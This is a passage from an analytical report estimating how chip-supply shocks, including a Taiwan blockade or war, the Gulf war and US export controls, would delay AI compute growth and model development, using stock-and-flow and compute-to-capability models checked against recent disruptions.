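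The model includes three channels. A shortage of chips cuts the output of industries that use them, and the model uses input-output tables to estimate the effect on those industries' suppliers. Tariffs, sanctions and closed ports reduce trade. Financial markets also fall, which Bloomberg represents as a jump in the VIX, a measure of how much investors expect share prices to swing. This table gives the main assumptions and first-year results for the three harmful paths.

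| | Higher tension | Blockade | War |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output lost in advanced electronics | no figure given | 60% | 75% outside China |
| Output lost in other chip-using industries | no figure given | 30% | 65% outside China |
| US–China trade | 25% tariffs | 50% tariffs | stops |
| Tariffs between US allies and China | 5% | 25% | 50% |
| Jump in the VIX | no figure given | 2 standard deviations | 5 standard deviations |
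| World GDP | −0.2% | −5.3% | −9.6% |
| US GDP | −0.2% | −3.2% | −6.6% |
| China's GDP | −0.6% | −8.9% | −11% |
| Taiwan's GDP | no figure given | −12.5% | −40% (assumed) |

The blockade figures follow from Taiwan's share of production capacity, which is 62% for cutting-edge logic and 31% for less advanced chips. In a war, China also stops exporting its own chips, and factories elsewhere lose Taiwanese materials and packaging. Chinese manufacturers still have domestic chips but face a 30% shortfall. The war costs the world $10.6 trillion in its first year. South Korea's GDP falls by 23%, Japan's by 14.7% and the European Union's by 10.9%. Rapprochement brings modest gains to China, Taiwan and the United States.

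If an industry loses both chips and export customers, the model counts only the larger loss. This is sensible because a car that can't be built for lack of chips could otherwise be counted again as a lost export sale.

Bloomberg assumes that both the war and the blockade last a year, so that they can be compared with its other scenarios. It considers a war of a few months plausible and expects a blockade to end much sooner than a year. A shorter crisis doesn't reduce the damage in proportion, because the factories still need time to restart. With the illustrative numbers used earlier, a year-long halt eliminates 83% of a year's AI chips. A 13-week halt eliminates 38%, nearly twice the 21% obtained by dividing the full-year loss by four.

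### Does output fall in line with chip supply?

The war and blockade results depend heavily on the assumption that an industry's output falls by the same percentage as its chip supply. Bloomberg bases this assumption on the idea of a "golden screw", a part without which production stops. It says that stockpiles could reduce the damage and that irreplaceable Taiwanese chips could increase it. If every industry that depends on chips stopped completely, a war would cost more than 15% of world GDP.

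Assuming that output falls in proportion to average chip supply understates the "golden screw" problem, in which the scarcest part limits production. Suppose a product needs three different chips, and a crisis leaves 100% of the normal supply of one, 70% of another and 10% of the third. Average supply has fallen by 40%, so a proportional rule predicts 60% of normal output, but the factory can build only 10%.

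The rule can also be too pessimistic. If only 40% of the supply of an interchangeable chip remains, manufacturers will put it in their most profitable products, so they will lose less than 60% of their revenue.

A single percentage for all advanced electronics hides large differences between products. In the same study, Bloomberg's industry analysts estimate that Apple could lose more than 90% of its iPhone sales in a war, and that worldwide smartphone sales could fall by as much as 80%. They estimate that the PC market would lose only 30–40% of its revenue, partly because Intel has over 70% of the market for PC processors.

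For AI chips, a 60% loss of production is probably too low an estimate for a complete closure of Taiwan, because packaging would limit production to about 10% of normal. An analyst could use 90% as the central estimate while the closure lasts and 60% as a low case. Both figures measure lost chip production, not lost computing capacity, since the chips already in data centres keep working.

### The stock-and-flow model

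To find the effect on total capacity, the analyst adds the chips that still arrive to those already installed:

next stock = surviving stock + flow × (1 − share lost)

Suppose developers start with a stock of 100 units, retire no chips and would double the stock every year without a supply break. In the first year they would add 100 units and reach 200. If a break removes 60% of that year's additions, they add 40 and reach 140.

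The baseline passed 140 before the year was over, and the delay is the time since then. For a stock that doubles every year,

delay in months = 12 × log₂(baseline stock ÷ shocked stock)

This gives 12 × log₂(200 ÷ 140), or 6.2 months. The stock is 30% smaller than planned, but it was growing so quickly that developers are only about half a year behind.

The result doesn't depend much on the growth rate. In the more cautious version of the baseline, the world's stock grows from about 40 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 90 million a year later. Losing 60% of the additions would leave 60 million, a delay of 6.0 months at the baseline's growth rate.

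Ignoring retirements is reasonable in a shortage because owners would keep old chips running longer, but attacks on data centres would reduce the stock. If strikes also destroyed 5 of the original 100 units, the stock would reach 135 and the delay would grow to 6.8 months.

The model also assumes that a powered site is available for every chip. If power is the binding constraint, the analyst should first subtract from the estimated loss the chips that would have stayed in storage anyway.

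### Why the recovery rule matters

The delay after the first year depends on what happens to later additions. In this illustrative table, every path loses 60% of the first year's additions. Each cell gives the year-end stock and the delay in months.

| Recovery rule | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shock | 200 | 400 | 800 |
| Additions return to the old schedule | 140; 6.2 | 340; 2.8 | 740; 1.3 |
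| Growth resumes from the lower base | 140; 6.2 | 280; 6.2 | 560; 6.2 |
| Plants destroyed, others expand as planned | 140; 6.2 | 220; 10.3 | 380; 12.9 |
| Plants destroyed, others don't expand | 140; 6.2 | 180; 13.8 | 220; 22.3 |

If additions return to the old schedule, developers never get the missing 60 units back, but those units soon become a small part of a much larger stock. If growth resumes from the lower base, the stock stays 6.2 months behind its original path. After three years, the delay from the same initial loss can be about one month or nearly two years, so a scenario that gives only the initial loss is incomplete.

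If a blockade ends with the factories intact, the recovery would probably fall between the first two recovery rules. Bloomberg expects recovery to begin when the blockade lifts but thinks exports could take months to restart if factories have stood idle. Existing plants could then return to full output, but the 13 that TSMC is building in Taiwan would have lost months of construction. Growth from the lower base would add 140 units in the second year instead of the planned 200. An analyst can choose a number between 140 and 200 by estimating how much planned capacity would open late.

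The delay also depends on whether the missing chips were never made or were only stuck in Taiwan. If factories keep working for the first weeks of a blockade, the chips they finish in that time can ship when it ends, which shortens the delay. Factories can't easily make up for idle weeks, because TSMC's most advanced lines already run close to full capacity.

Destroyed plants take far longer to replace. According to Bloomberg, a Chinese attack might damage chip factories even if its missiles were aimed at military targets, because many of these are close to industrial areas. Wei said in April that a new factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full production. The total is three to five years in normal conditions. Rebuilding after a war could take longer, because several companies would be ordering lithography machines from ASML at the same time, and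 some of the engineers who know how to run the factories might have left Taiwan.

If the surviving plants expand as planned and replacements restore half of the missing additions in the fourth year and all of them in the fifth, the delay falls from 12.9 months to 9.2 and then to 4.0. This assumption is optimistic because the replacements must match what the lost plants would have produced after years of growth. Rebuilding the destroyed plants at their original size would supply only 60 units a year, less than 4% of the 1,600 that the baseline adds in the fifth year.

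## Convert lost compute into delay in model development

If the stock of chips falls six months behind, models may not fall behind by the same amount, because better training methods also improve models and a developer short of chips can choose which work to cut. The analyst therefore needs a rule for estimating how much less capable models will be with less compute, and a sense of when that rule fails.

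### From R&D compute to the time horizon

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) derives a rule for converting lost compute into delay from two trends. METR's time horizon grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025, and the compute OpenAI used for research and training grew roughly exponentially over the same period. The paper's model connects the two trends through algorithms, the methods developers use to turn compute into ability.

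It starts by assuming that ability depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency:

Y = F(A × C)

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is efficiency. Doubling A has the same effect as doubling C. Efficiency in turn improves through experiments:

rate of change of A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute that developers spend on experiments. λ measures how much extra experiments help, and a larger β means that new ideas get harder to find as methods improve. Economists use the same equation to model how research drives economic growth. If E grows at a constant rate, A's growth rate settles at λ/β times that rate.

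If training and experiments also keep constant shares of R&D compute, the two equations combine into one:

growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R&D compute

Here γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. Because both growth rates were steady until 2025, the multiplier in front of compute growth must have been steady too. If it stays steady, halving the growth rate of R&D compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

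The published estimates agree fairly well. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.454 and take λ/β = 0.95 from earlier work, which gives a multiplier of 0.89. In OpenAI's record, compute and time horizon grew at nearly the same rate, so the multiplier should be close to 1. The agreement is mildly reassuring because the estimate of γ comes from other companies' models.

### The test on Llama and Qwen

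Those other models are Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family includes models of several sizes built with the same methods, so efficiency stays fixed while training compute varies. If γ is constant, a plot of the logarithm of time horizon against the logarithm of compute should be a straight line with the same slope for both families.

Whitfill and colleagues had 30 data points. They inferred Qwen's time horizons from benchmark scores and ran METR's tasks on the Llama models, though less carefully than METR usually does. A single slope explained most of the variation within the groups, with an R² of 0.906, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The line flattened for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained all its Llama sizes on the same text, which gave the larger models less text relative to their size. Adjusting for this raised the R² to 0.949.

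A curve with diminishing returns to compute fits slightly better still, at 0.972. The test supports a close link between compute and ability over about four orders of magnitude, but it doesn't establish that the link is a straight line. It also covers only two families, both from before the boom in reasoning models, and Whitfill and colleagues don't consider it decisive.

### Working out the delay

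In METR's (2026) original data, the time horizon doubled about every seven months. Suppose a shock halves the growth of R&D compute for one year, after which growth returns to its old rate. During that year the time horizon doubles every 14 months:

planned growth: 12 ÷ 7 = 1.71 doublings

growth after the shock: 12 ÷ 14 = 0.86 doublings

delay: (1.71 − 0.86) × 7 months = 6 months

The doubling time cancels out, which leaves a simpler formula:

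delay = length of the slowdown × share of growth lost

The seven-month doubling time is out of date. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of ability, driven by reasoning models. If the time horizon now doubled every four months, for example, the delay would still be six months, but the time horizon at the end of the year would be 65% below plan instead of 45%.

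The latest doubling time therefore matters for estimating how much less capable models will be on a given date, but it is getting harder to measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on its current tasks, and METR timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report both fast progress and growing difficulty in measuring it. Estimates of the growth rate are less sensitive to errors in the human completion times than estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked the uncertainty in the human times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor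 of 2.3.

The formula also agrees with the stock-and-flow model. In that model's supply break, the stock grew from 100 to 140 instead of 200, which is 0.49 doublings instead of one. Measured in doublings, it lost 51% of its growth, which the formula converts to the same 6.2-month delay as the model. If developers keep the same share of chips for research and growth resumes from the lower base, models will eventually also be 6.2 months late. Diminishing returns don't change this, because compute still passes through the same levels, but later.

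### When the slowdown lasts

A permanent slowdown is worse, and the delay is longer for more distant milestones. If compute growth falls to a fraction φ of its old rate and stays there, a milestone that was M months away takes M ÷ φ months to reach. If growth halves, a milestone one year away arrives one year late, and one four years away arrives four years late.

Whitfill and colleagues applied this reasoning to OpenAI's spending forecasts, which the press reported in September 2025. In their projection, OpenAI's compute keeps growing at close to its old rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Models then reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability the delay is seven years, because models would reach that milestone later and more of the progress toward it would happen in the slow period. With diminishing returns, even the delay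 to a one-week horizon grows from two years to seven.

The dates in this projection are outdated, because AI capabilities have improved faster than the trend it assumed and spending plans have risen, but the pattern is still useful. A scenario in which the world loses Taiwanese chip factories for years belongs with the permanent slowdown. Its delay can't be a single number, so the analyst has to specify which milestone is being delayed.

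### Why a short interruption costs less

The proportional rule assumes that efficiency has settled into steady growth. Whitfill and colleagues think settling takes months after a change in compute. A short interruption can end before then, in which case the rule overstates the delay.

Suppose a developer's R&D compute doubles every year, and a power cut halves it for three months before it returns to schedule. The developer loses half of three months' experiments, so the delay is much shorter than a year, even though compute falls to its level of a year earlier. In the simplest version of the model, where λ and β both equal 1, efficiency is proportional to cumulative experimental compute. The missing experiments leave efficiency 8% below plan at the end of the power cut and 4% below a year later, because cumulative experimental compute has doubled by then. With training compute back on plan,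 the time horizon is about three weeks behind at first and less than two weeks behind a year later.

A short interruption can delay a model more by stopping its training run than by preventing experiments. If the power cut stops a large training run halfway, that run finishes three months late unless the developer can move it to other chips. Analysts should therefore estimate the delay from short interruptions run by run and use the growth formula only for shocks that last a year or more.

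### Whether AI researchers can replace compute

The model's most disputed assumption is that only compute drives algorithmic progress, but including human researchers in the model changes the result little. OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.6-fold a year. When Whitfill and colleagues account for staff, halving compute growth cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%, so a year-long slowdown causes a delay of 5.4 months.

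AI systems that do research could matter far more, because developers can add them much faster than they can hire people. The model rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI improves itself at an accelerating pace without extra compute. Whether that is possible depends largely on how easily research labour can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, enough of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, but if it is below 1, the scarce input limits overall progress.

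*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The two versions of its model give divergent results, so the data can't yet settle the value of σ.

An illustration shows how much depends on it. Suppose research output follows

output = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

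where K is compute and L is research labour, and both start at 1. AI then raises labour tenfold, and a supply break removes 30% of the compute.

| | σ = 0.5: compute holds research back | σ = 2: labour can replace compute |
|---|---|---|
| Output with full compute | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| Output with 30% less compute | 1.3 | 4.0 |
| Output lost | 28% | 8% |
| Output lost if AI labour also falls by 30% | 30% | 30% |

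The last row matters because AI researchers also run on chips. If a shortage cuts AI labour and experiments equally, research output falls by 30% whatever the value of σ. Being able to substitute labour for compute protects a developer only if the developer keeps its AI researchers running and cuts its compute use elsewhere.

The best recent evidence comes from Anthropic, which gave METR unusually close access to its research. Anthropic's internal index of model ability has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought AI had probably caused much of the acceleration but had no decisive evidence. Outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic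 in October 2026* (2026) treats as most informative.

In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought points out that Anthropic's training compute did not grow any faster over the same period. He concludes that this counts against the extreme view that extra research labour barely helps without extra compute. He finds it more plausible that compute limits the speed-up to several times today's pace, a view this evidence doesn't test. If he is right, a supply break would slow research modestly now and more in later years, as the speed-up from AI labour approaches that limit.

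The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments, noting that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. AI agents were then too weak to have caused that speedup. Anthropic's models showed no such jump at the time, so their later jump may have come from Anthropic adopting the same training method, large-scale reinforcement learning, about a year after OpenAI.

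These explanations imply different delays. Suppose compute growth used to produce one unit of progress a year, and total progress is now 1.9 units a year. If AI labour added the other 0.9 and doesn't depend on new chips, halving compute growth removes 0.5 of the 1.9 units, or 26%. A year-long slowdown then delays development by 3.2 months. If reinforcement learning instead made every unit of compute more productive, halving compute growth halves total progress, and the delay is six months. Three to six months is a reasonable working range for a developer that doesn't move chips between uses.

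Evidence on individual researchers can't narrow the range much. METR (2026) cites self-reported productivity gains of about twofold in its own research and about fourfold in Anthropic's report on its Mythos Preview model, and both reports urge caution. A researcher who writes code four times as fast may still have to wait for the experiment to finish. In July, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham listed possible bottlenecks for METR (2026), including data, training compute and experiments. They did not find overwhelming evidence for any of them and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Whitfill was also lead author on the model that rules out such an acceleration, so that model is best read as a conditional calculation.

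A chip shortage might slow some kinds of algorithmic progress more than others. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using public methods and datasets from different years. They found that between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Collecting and filtering text needs some compute, but probably less than testing new designs at scale, so progress from data might survive a chip shortage fairly well. Some improvements, however, help only in very large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a design that saves 10% of compute at a small scale but makes training four times as efficient at a large one. A developer that can't build larger clusters would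 miss such gains as well as the compute. Davidson suspects that this dependence on scale would slow self-improving AI only slightly, given how companies probably measure their progress.

### What OpenAI's pretraining loss adds

Developers train a model in two main stages. In pretraining it learns to predict text, and in reinforcement learning it practises tasks and receives rewards for good answers. Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. In November 2026 OpenAI published this loss for 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code.

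In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. If loss depended only on compute, the usual scaling laws would predict a gradual slowing, since each doubling of compute reduces loss by less than the previous one.

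OpenAI may have been catching up after a delay, so this is weaker evidence than it looks that progress no longer depends on compute. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, using compute it already had. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 in much the same terms. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total compute also more than quadrupled in 2025, so it had plenty of compute for catching up. This explanation seems at least as likely as a sudden leap in AI-driven research, though both could be true.

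The measurement may also be misleading. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts that it is, but OpenAI admits that the sample of code is small.

Loss also doesn't capture improvements from the second stage of training. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, acknowledged this drawback when he published the company's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calling loss an excellent research tool but an incomplete basis for limits on AI development. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). Loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years apart, and Mowshowitz attributes nearly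 all of OpenAI's progress in that period to the later stages of training.

If OpenAI took up to two years to turn its extra chips into better pretraining, a developer's progress can fall well short of what its compute would allow. A break in chip supply might then delay that developer little at first, because it still has unused improvements to apply. A developer already making full use of its chips would be delayed much sooner.

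Developers can also shift their effort from pretraining to later stages of training. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI focused on those later stages, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). A company that can't assemble enough chips for a very large pretraining run could do the same and still release a better model. This approach works best when reinforcement learning is new and takes little compute to expand, so it will probably help less in 2027 than it did in 2025.

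### Shielding research at users' expense

The largest cushion for model development is the compute that serves users. If a developer plans to spend a share s of its compute on research and then finds itself a fraction x below plan, it can keep research on schedule by raising that share:

new research share = s ÷ (1 − x)

cut in users' compute = x ÷ (1 − s)

Suppose research was planned to use 50% of compute, roughly OpenAI's share in 2025, and total compute falls 30% below plan. Keeping research at its planned level raises its share to 0.5 ÷ 0.7, or about 71%, and users lose 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 60%, of the compute planned for them. This method stops working when the shortfall exceeds the users' planned share.

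The next table applies this to a developer left with 140 units of compute instead of the planned 200 after the same supply break. The developer had planned to give 100 units each to research and users, and to double both amounts every year. All the figures are illustrative.

| Research's share of compute | R&D compute | Users' compute | R&D compute behind plan | Users' compute behind plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
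| 50% | 70 | 70 | 6.2 months | 6.2 months |
| 60% | 84 | 56 | 3.0 months | 10.0 months |
| 71% | 100 | 40 | none | 15.9 months |

In the last row, users would get 40 units, a fifth less than the 50 they had a year earlier, before the shock, even though demand was expected to double. The developer could drop free accounts, set tighter limits or move customers to smaller models. To earn its planned revenue from 40 units instead of 100, it would have to charge 2.5 times as much for each unit.

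Prices might rise that far if every developer were short of chips at once. If only one were short, its customers would leave for rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic lack the hyperscalers' other profits, so losing that revenue could leave them with less compute for research the following year.

Moving the chips also takes some work, because a large pretraining run needs many chips close together with fast links between them, while the chips that serve users may be spread across smaller sites around the world. Reinforcement learning and AI research agents are less demanding, because much of their computation resembles serving users.

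Developers can protect the next model without taking compute from users by cutting experiments. In one of their checks, Whitfill and colleagues assume that training takes a tenth of R&D compute and experiments take the rest. In the first row of the table, research has 70 units instead of 100. If the developer keeps the planned 10 units for training, experiments fall by a third, from 90 units to 60. The next model could still arrive on time, but the loss would appear in later models, which would depend on discoveries that researchers hadn't made.

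A developer with few chips also has more reason to look for efficient methods, as Chinese developers have had under export controls. The model leaves out this incentive and makes efficiency depend on how many experiments researchers can run.

### Delay in training, release and wide use

A shock can move at least three dates for a model: when the developer finishes training it, when customers can first use it, and when most people who want it can use it. Whitfill and colleagues treat the steps from compute to deployed model as instantaneous, although they note that training alone takes time.

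Lost compute affects training with a lag because runs already under way continue on installed chips. gw cites outside estimates that the largest runs take three to four months. Suppose, for illustration, that chip deliveries stop on 1 January. The next large run was due to start on new chips in April, take four months and then go through two months of further training and safety tests. The first release affected would be the one due in October. For nine months, models would still arrive on schedule, and an observer could wrongly conclude that the shock had done no harm.

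Finishing a model and releasing it are separate decisions. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss data include an internal model that predicts text better than GPT-6.2, the company's most advanced public model in the data. A developer short of chips could likewise finish a model on time, then either use it for its own research and postpone the public release or sell access to a few customers at a high price. Outside measurements come later still, because METR publishes time horizons only for models that are already public and needs at least one to two weeks to test a model. It also can't test every release.

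How widely models are used depends on the compute left to serve users. In the table's last row, training is on time but users' compute is nearly 16 months behind, so protecting research compute shifts the delay from training to customer use. More efficient models could shorten that delay if they serve more people with each chip, but only efficiency gains that developers wouldn't have made anyway would reduce it.

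Time horizons are also a poor guide to how soon a model becomes useful at work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's measure with data from inside two AI companies. At 80% reliability, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of this gap is expected because METR uses self-contained, automatically scored tasks and finds that agents do worse on messier work. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend implied. If ability at real work grows more slowly than METR's trend, a delay of the same length means a smaller loss of useful ability.

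Which date to report depends on what the reader needs it for. A government worried about dangerous capabilities needs the date the model is trained, because a developer can use the model internally, or have it stolen, before any release. An employer planning to automate office work needs the date the model is widely used, which a chip shortage could delay by more than a year even if training stays on schedule.

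## Check the estimates against disruptions that have happened

The delays estimated so far depend on assumed restart times, cancellation rates and losses of compute. Measurements from past disruptions can replace some of these assumptions. The Gulf war provides evidence on how months of expensive gas affect the build-out, and American export controls provide evidence on how developers cope with too few chips. Earlier floods, fires and power cuts provide restart times.

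### How to use a past disruption

The analyst starts with a prediction that someone published before the outcome was clear, then finds the outcome. The last step is to estimate what would have happened anyway, because only the difference counts:

effect of the disruption = actual outcome − outcome without the disruption

Nobody can observe the last term, so analysts estimate it from the earlier trend, the reasons companies give, or places the disruption didn't reach. Suppose the share of European data-centre projects running late rises from 20% to 35% during a war, while the American share rises from 20% to 30%. American gas stayed cheap, so gas prices can't explain the 10-point increase there. If Europe's share would have risen by the same amount without expensive gas, then expensive gas accounts for only 5 of its 15 points. This method misses effects of the war that delay projects in both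 places, such as higher interest rates, because the subtraction removes them.

A correct prediction is also stronger evidence of a forecaster's understanding when it departs from the trend. AI spending was already growing fast, so a forecaster who expected it to keep growing through the war could have been right without understanding the war.

### What Epoch AI expected from the Gulf war

In April 2026 Epoch AI rated how likely a prolonged war was to disrupt five parts of the AI supply chain. Epoch assumed the Strait of Hormuz would stay closed for many more months and the war would not escalate dramatically. The strait has since reopened for only about three weeks, so the ratings can be compared with what happened.

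| Part of the chain | Risk of disruption, April 2026 | Outcome by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Chip factories in Asia | Low | TSMC's output rose |
| Data centres in the United States | Low | Many delays, mostly from power connections, contractors and local opposition |
| Data centres in Europe and the rest of Asia | Medium | Some projects stopped, but not openly because of energy prices |
| Data centres in the Gulf | Medium to high | Amazon could not restore its Bahrain region or one of its three UAE zones |
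| Investment from the Gulf | High | Too early to score |

The rating for chip factories has held up best. TSMC's output kept growing despite the loss of Qatari helium. It might have grown faster in peacetime, but the most advanced lines were already nearly full, so the war can't have reduced output much. The rise in gas prices also grew to more than twice what Epoch AI had seen in April.

Hyperscalers' spending also held up, as Epoch AI expected. Five months into the war, The Irish Times reported that Microsoft had signed $130 billion in data centre leases (*Microsoft signs $130bn in data centre leases*, 2026). *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Amazon still planned to spend $220 billion on infrastructure in 2026 after losing sites to Iranian drones.

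There is less evidence for Europe and Asia, where Epoch AI thought expensive energy could stop some projects. Microsoft withdrew from a plan to rent a British data centre from Nscale, a smaller cloud company, in October. The Hong Kong newspaper 信報's report *AI丨因雲商Iren計劃延期 微軟據報削減數據中心支出* attributes the withdrawal to a delay in connecting the site to the grid. Google's two projects in Finland were stopped after a local outcry. Neither case shows that expensive gas made a data centre unprofitable.

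Grid queues and planning disputes were also getting worse before the war. In April the IEA reported that bottlenecks had tightened over the previous year, including in planning systems struggling with the number of applications. An analyst should therefore assume that many of these projects would have been late anyway.

Local opposition is harder to separate from the war. The IEA notes that the energy crisis has added to public concern about energy prices, and people worried about their bills may fight a new data centre harder. Developers may also give up on a difficult permit sooner when they expect power to be expensive. The war could therefore have indirectly caused some of the delays that companies attribute to local opposition.

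The illustration in the energy section assumed that developers would cancel 20% of planned capacity in regions with more expensive power. No evidence so far supports a figure that high, but nine months is too short to rule it out. Many projects that developers rejected in 2026 would have opened in 2028, and the public may never hear of them.

### Microsoft's $5 billion

Microsoft lowered its 2026 spending forecast twice in the second half of the year, once because of an accounting change and once because data centres were late. Both cuts could be mistaken for effects of the war.

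In July, Microsoft told investors that it now expected to spend about $175 billion. It had extended the assumed life of its data centres from 15 to 25 years, so more of its future leases would count as operating leases. Microsoft's capital spending figure includes finance leases but not operating leases. Its investment plans for the year were otherwise unchanged, so an analyst who compared only the totals would have mistakenly recorded a cut in construction.

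On the same call, Microsoft forecast capital spending of over $50 billion for July to September. *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the actual figure was $45.2 billion. Microsoft's press release, *FY27 Q1*, doesn't include its forecasts, which the company gives on the earnings call. *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026) reports that on the FY27 Q1 earnings call, finance chief Amy Hood gave a new forecast of about $170 billion for 2026 and over $50 billion for the last quarter of that year.

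The quarter's shortfall and the cut to the year's forecast are therefore probably the same $5 billion, so adding them would count it twice. Microsoft cut the year's forecast by about as much as the quarter's spending fell short, which suggests that it didn't expect to catch up by December.

According to 信報, it was the third earnings call on which Hood had said outside companies were delivering capacity late. One of those companies was reportedly IREN, whose project in Childress, Texas, fell behind schedule as it came under pressure from rising loan costs. Microsoft had agreed to spend $9.7 billion over five years renting servers there. It is unclear how much of the $5 billion came from IREN.

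Gas prices are an unlikely cause, since Texas has plenty of cheap gas. Loan costs are a more plausible link to the war, but lenders also charge more when a young company borrows heavily and its projects run late, so the war may have had little effect.

Even if the war caused the whole $5 billion shortfall, that is only 3% of Microsoft's July forecast and about 0.7% of what the four largest hyperscalers planned to spend in 2026. Weak demand doesn't explain the shortfall. Revenue from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, grew 48% from a year earlier, and the company added 24 data centres during the quarter.

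### Attacked sites and Gulf money

The damage to Amazon's data centres is the war's clearest effect on computing, since drones caused it directly. On 15 September, six months after the strikes, Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business, told customers that it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or only in one of its three UAE zones. Customers had to move their work to other regions, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that Amazon gave no date for recovery.

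An AWS zone is one or more data centres that are meant to keep working if another zone fails. The strikes damaged several zones in Bahrain, more than the services were designed to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). Suppose each of three zones has a 1% chance of being destroyed in a year. If the risks are independent, the chance of losing at least two in the same year is about 0.03%. But an enemy that can hit one zone can probably hit the others, so the real chance could be close to 1%.

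Iran also attacked an Oracle data centre. Epoch AI describes the Amazon and Oracle sites as non-AI facilities, so the attacks probably removed very little of the world's AI compute. They are still useful for estimating repair times in scenarios. A scenario in which missiles badly damage an AI data centre should treat its chips as lost, or at least out of use for more than six months.

Stargate UAE would be a much larger loss, because it is planned to reach five gigawatts eventually. Iran's threat to destroy it justifies including an attack in a scenario, but estimates can't be checked against a threat. A better test is whether the site opens on time. When OpenAI announced the project in 2025, it expected the first 200 megawatts to start operating in 2026. An analyst should compare that date with the actual opening and determine whether any delay came from the war or from ordinary construction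 problems.

Tom's Hardware reported that in September the UAE was considering underground data centres, which suggests that it still wanted to host them despite the extra cost. Even before these plans, Epoch AI doubted that the Gulf would ever host more than about 10% of the world's AI data centres. The region's economy is small, and energy costs more in the UAE than in the United States. If Epoch AI is right, losing every planned Gulf site would reduce the world's future AI data centre capacity by at most about a tenth, and by less if developers could build elsewhere.

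Gulf investment will take longest to check because state funds tend to publish their accounts long after the year ends. Pledges often cover several years, so Saudi and UAE funds could keep to the strategies their governments stood by in March and still pay out less. The useful comparison is between what the funds paid AI companies in 2025 and in 2026.

The growth in total AI spending doesn't show whether new Gulf investment has fallen, because Gulf money is only a few per cent of the total and other investors may have replaced any that was lost. For now, a scenario should test both no change in new Gulf money and a complete loss of it.

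### Chinese developers under American chip controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. These restrictions are the closest thing to a long test of what happens when developers can't buy enough chips. The effect looks small at first sight. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) calculates from benchmark scores that on 3 December 2026 the best Chinese open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models.

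The three-month lag may differ from the delay that the controls caused. American developers might have led anyway because they started earlier and had more money, and Chinese developers found ways around the controls. Suppose, for illustration, that Chinese developers would have been one month behind without controls and ten months behind under controls that nobody could evade. A measured lag of three months would then mean that the actual controls delayed them by two months, while controls that nobody could evade would have delayed them by nine.

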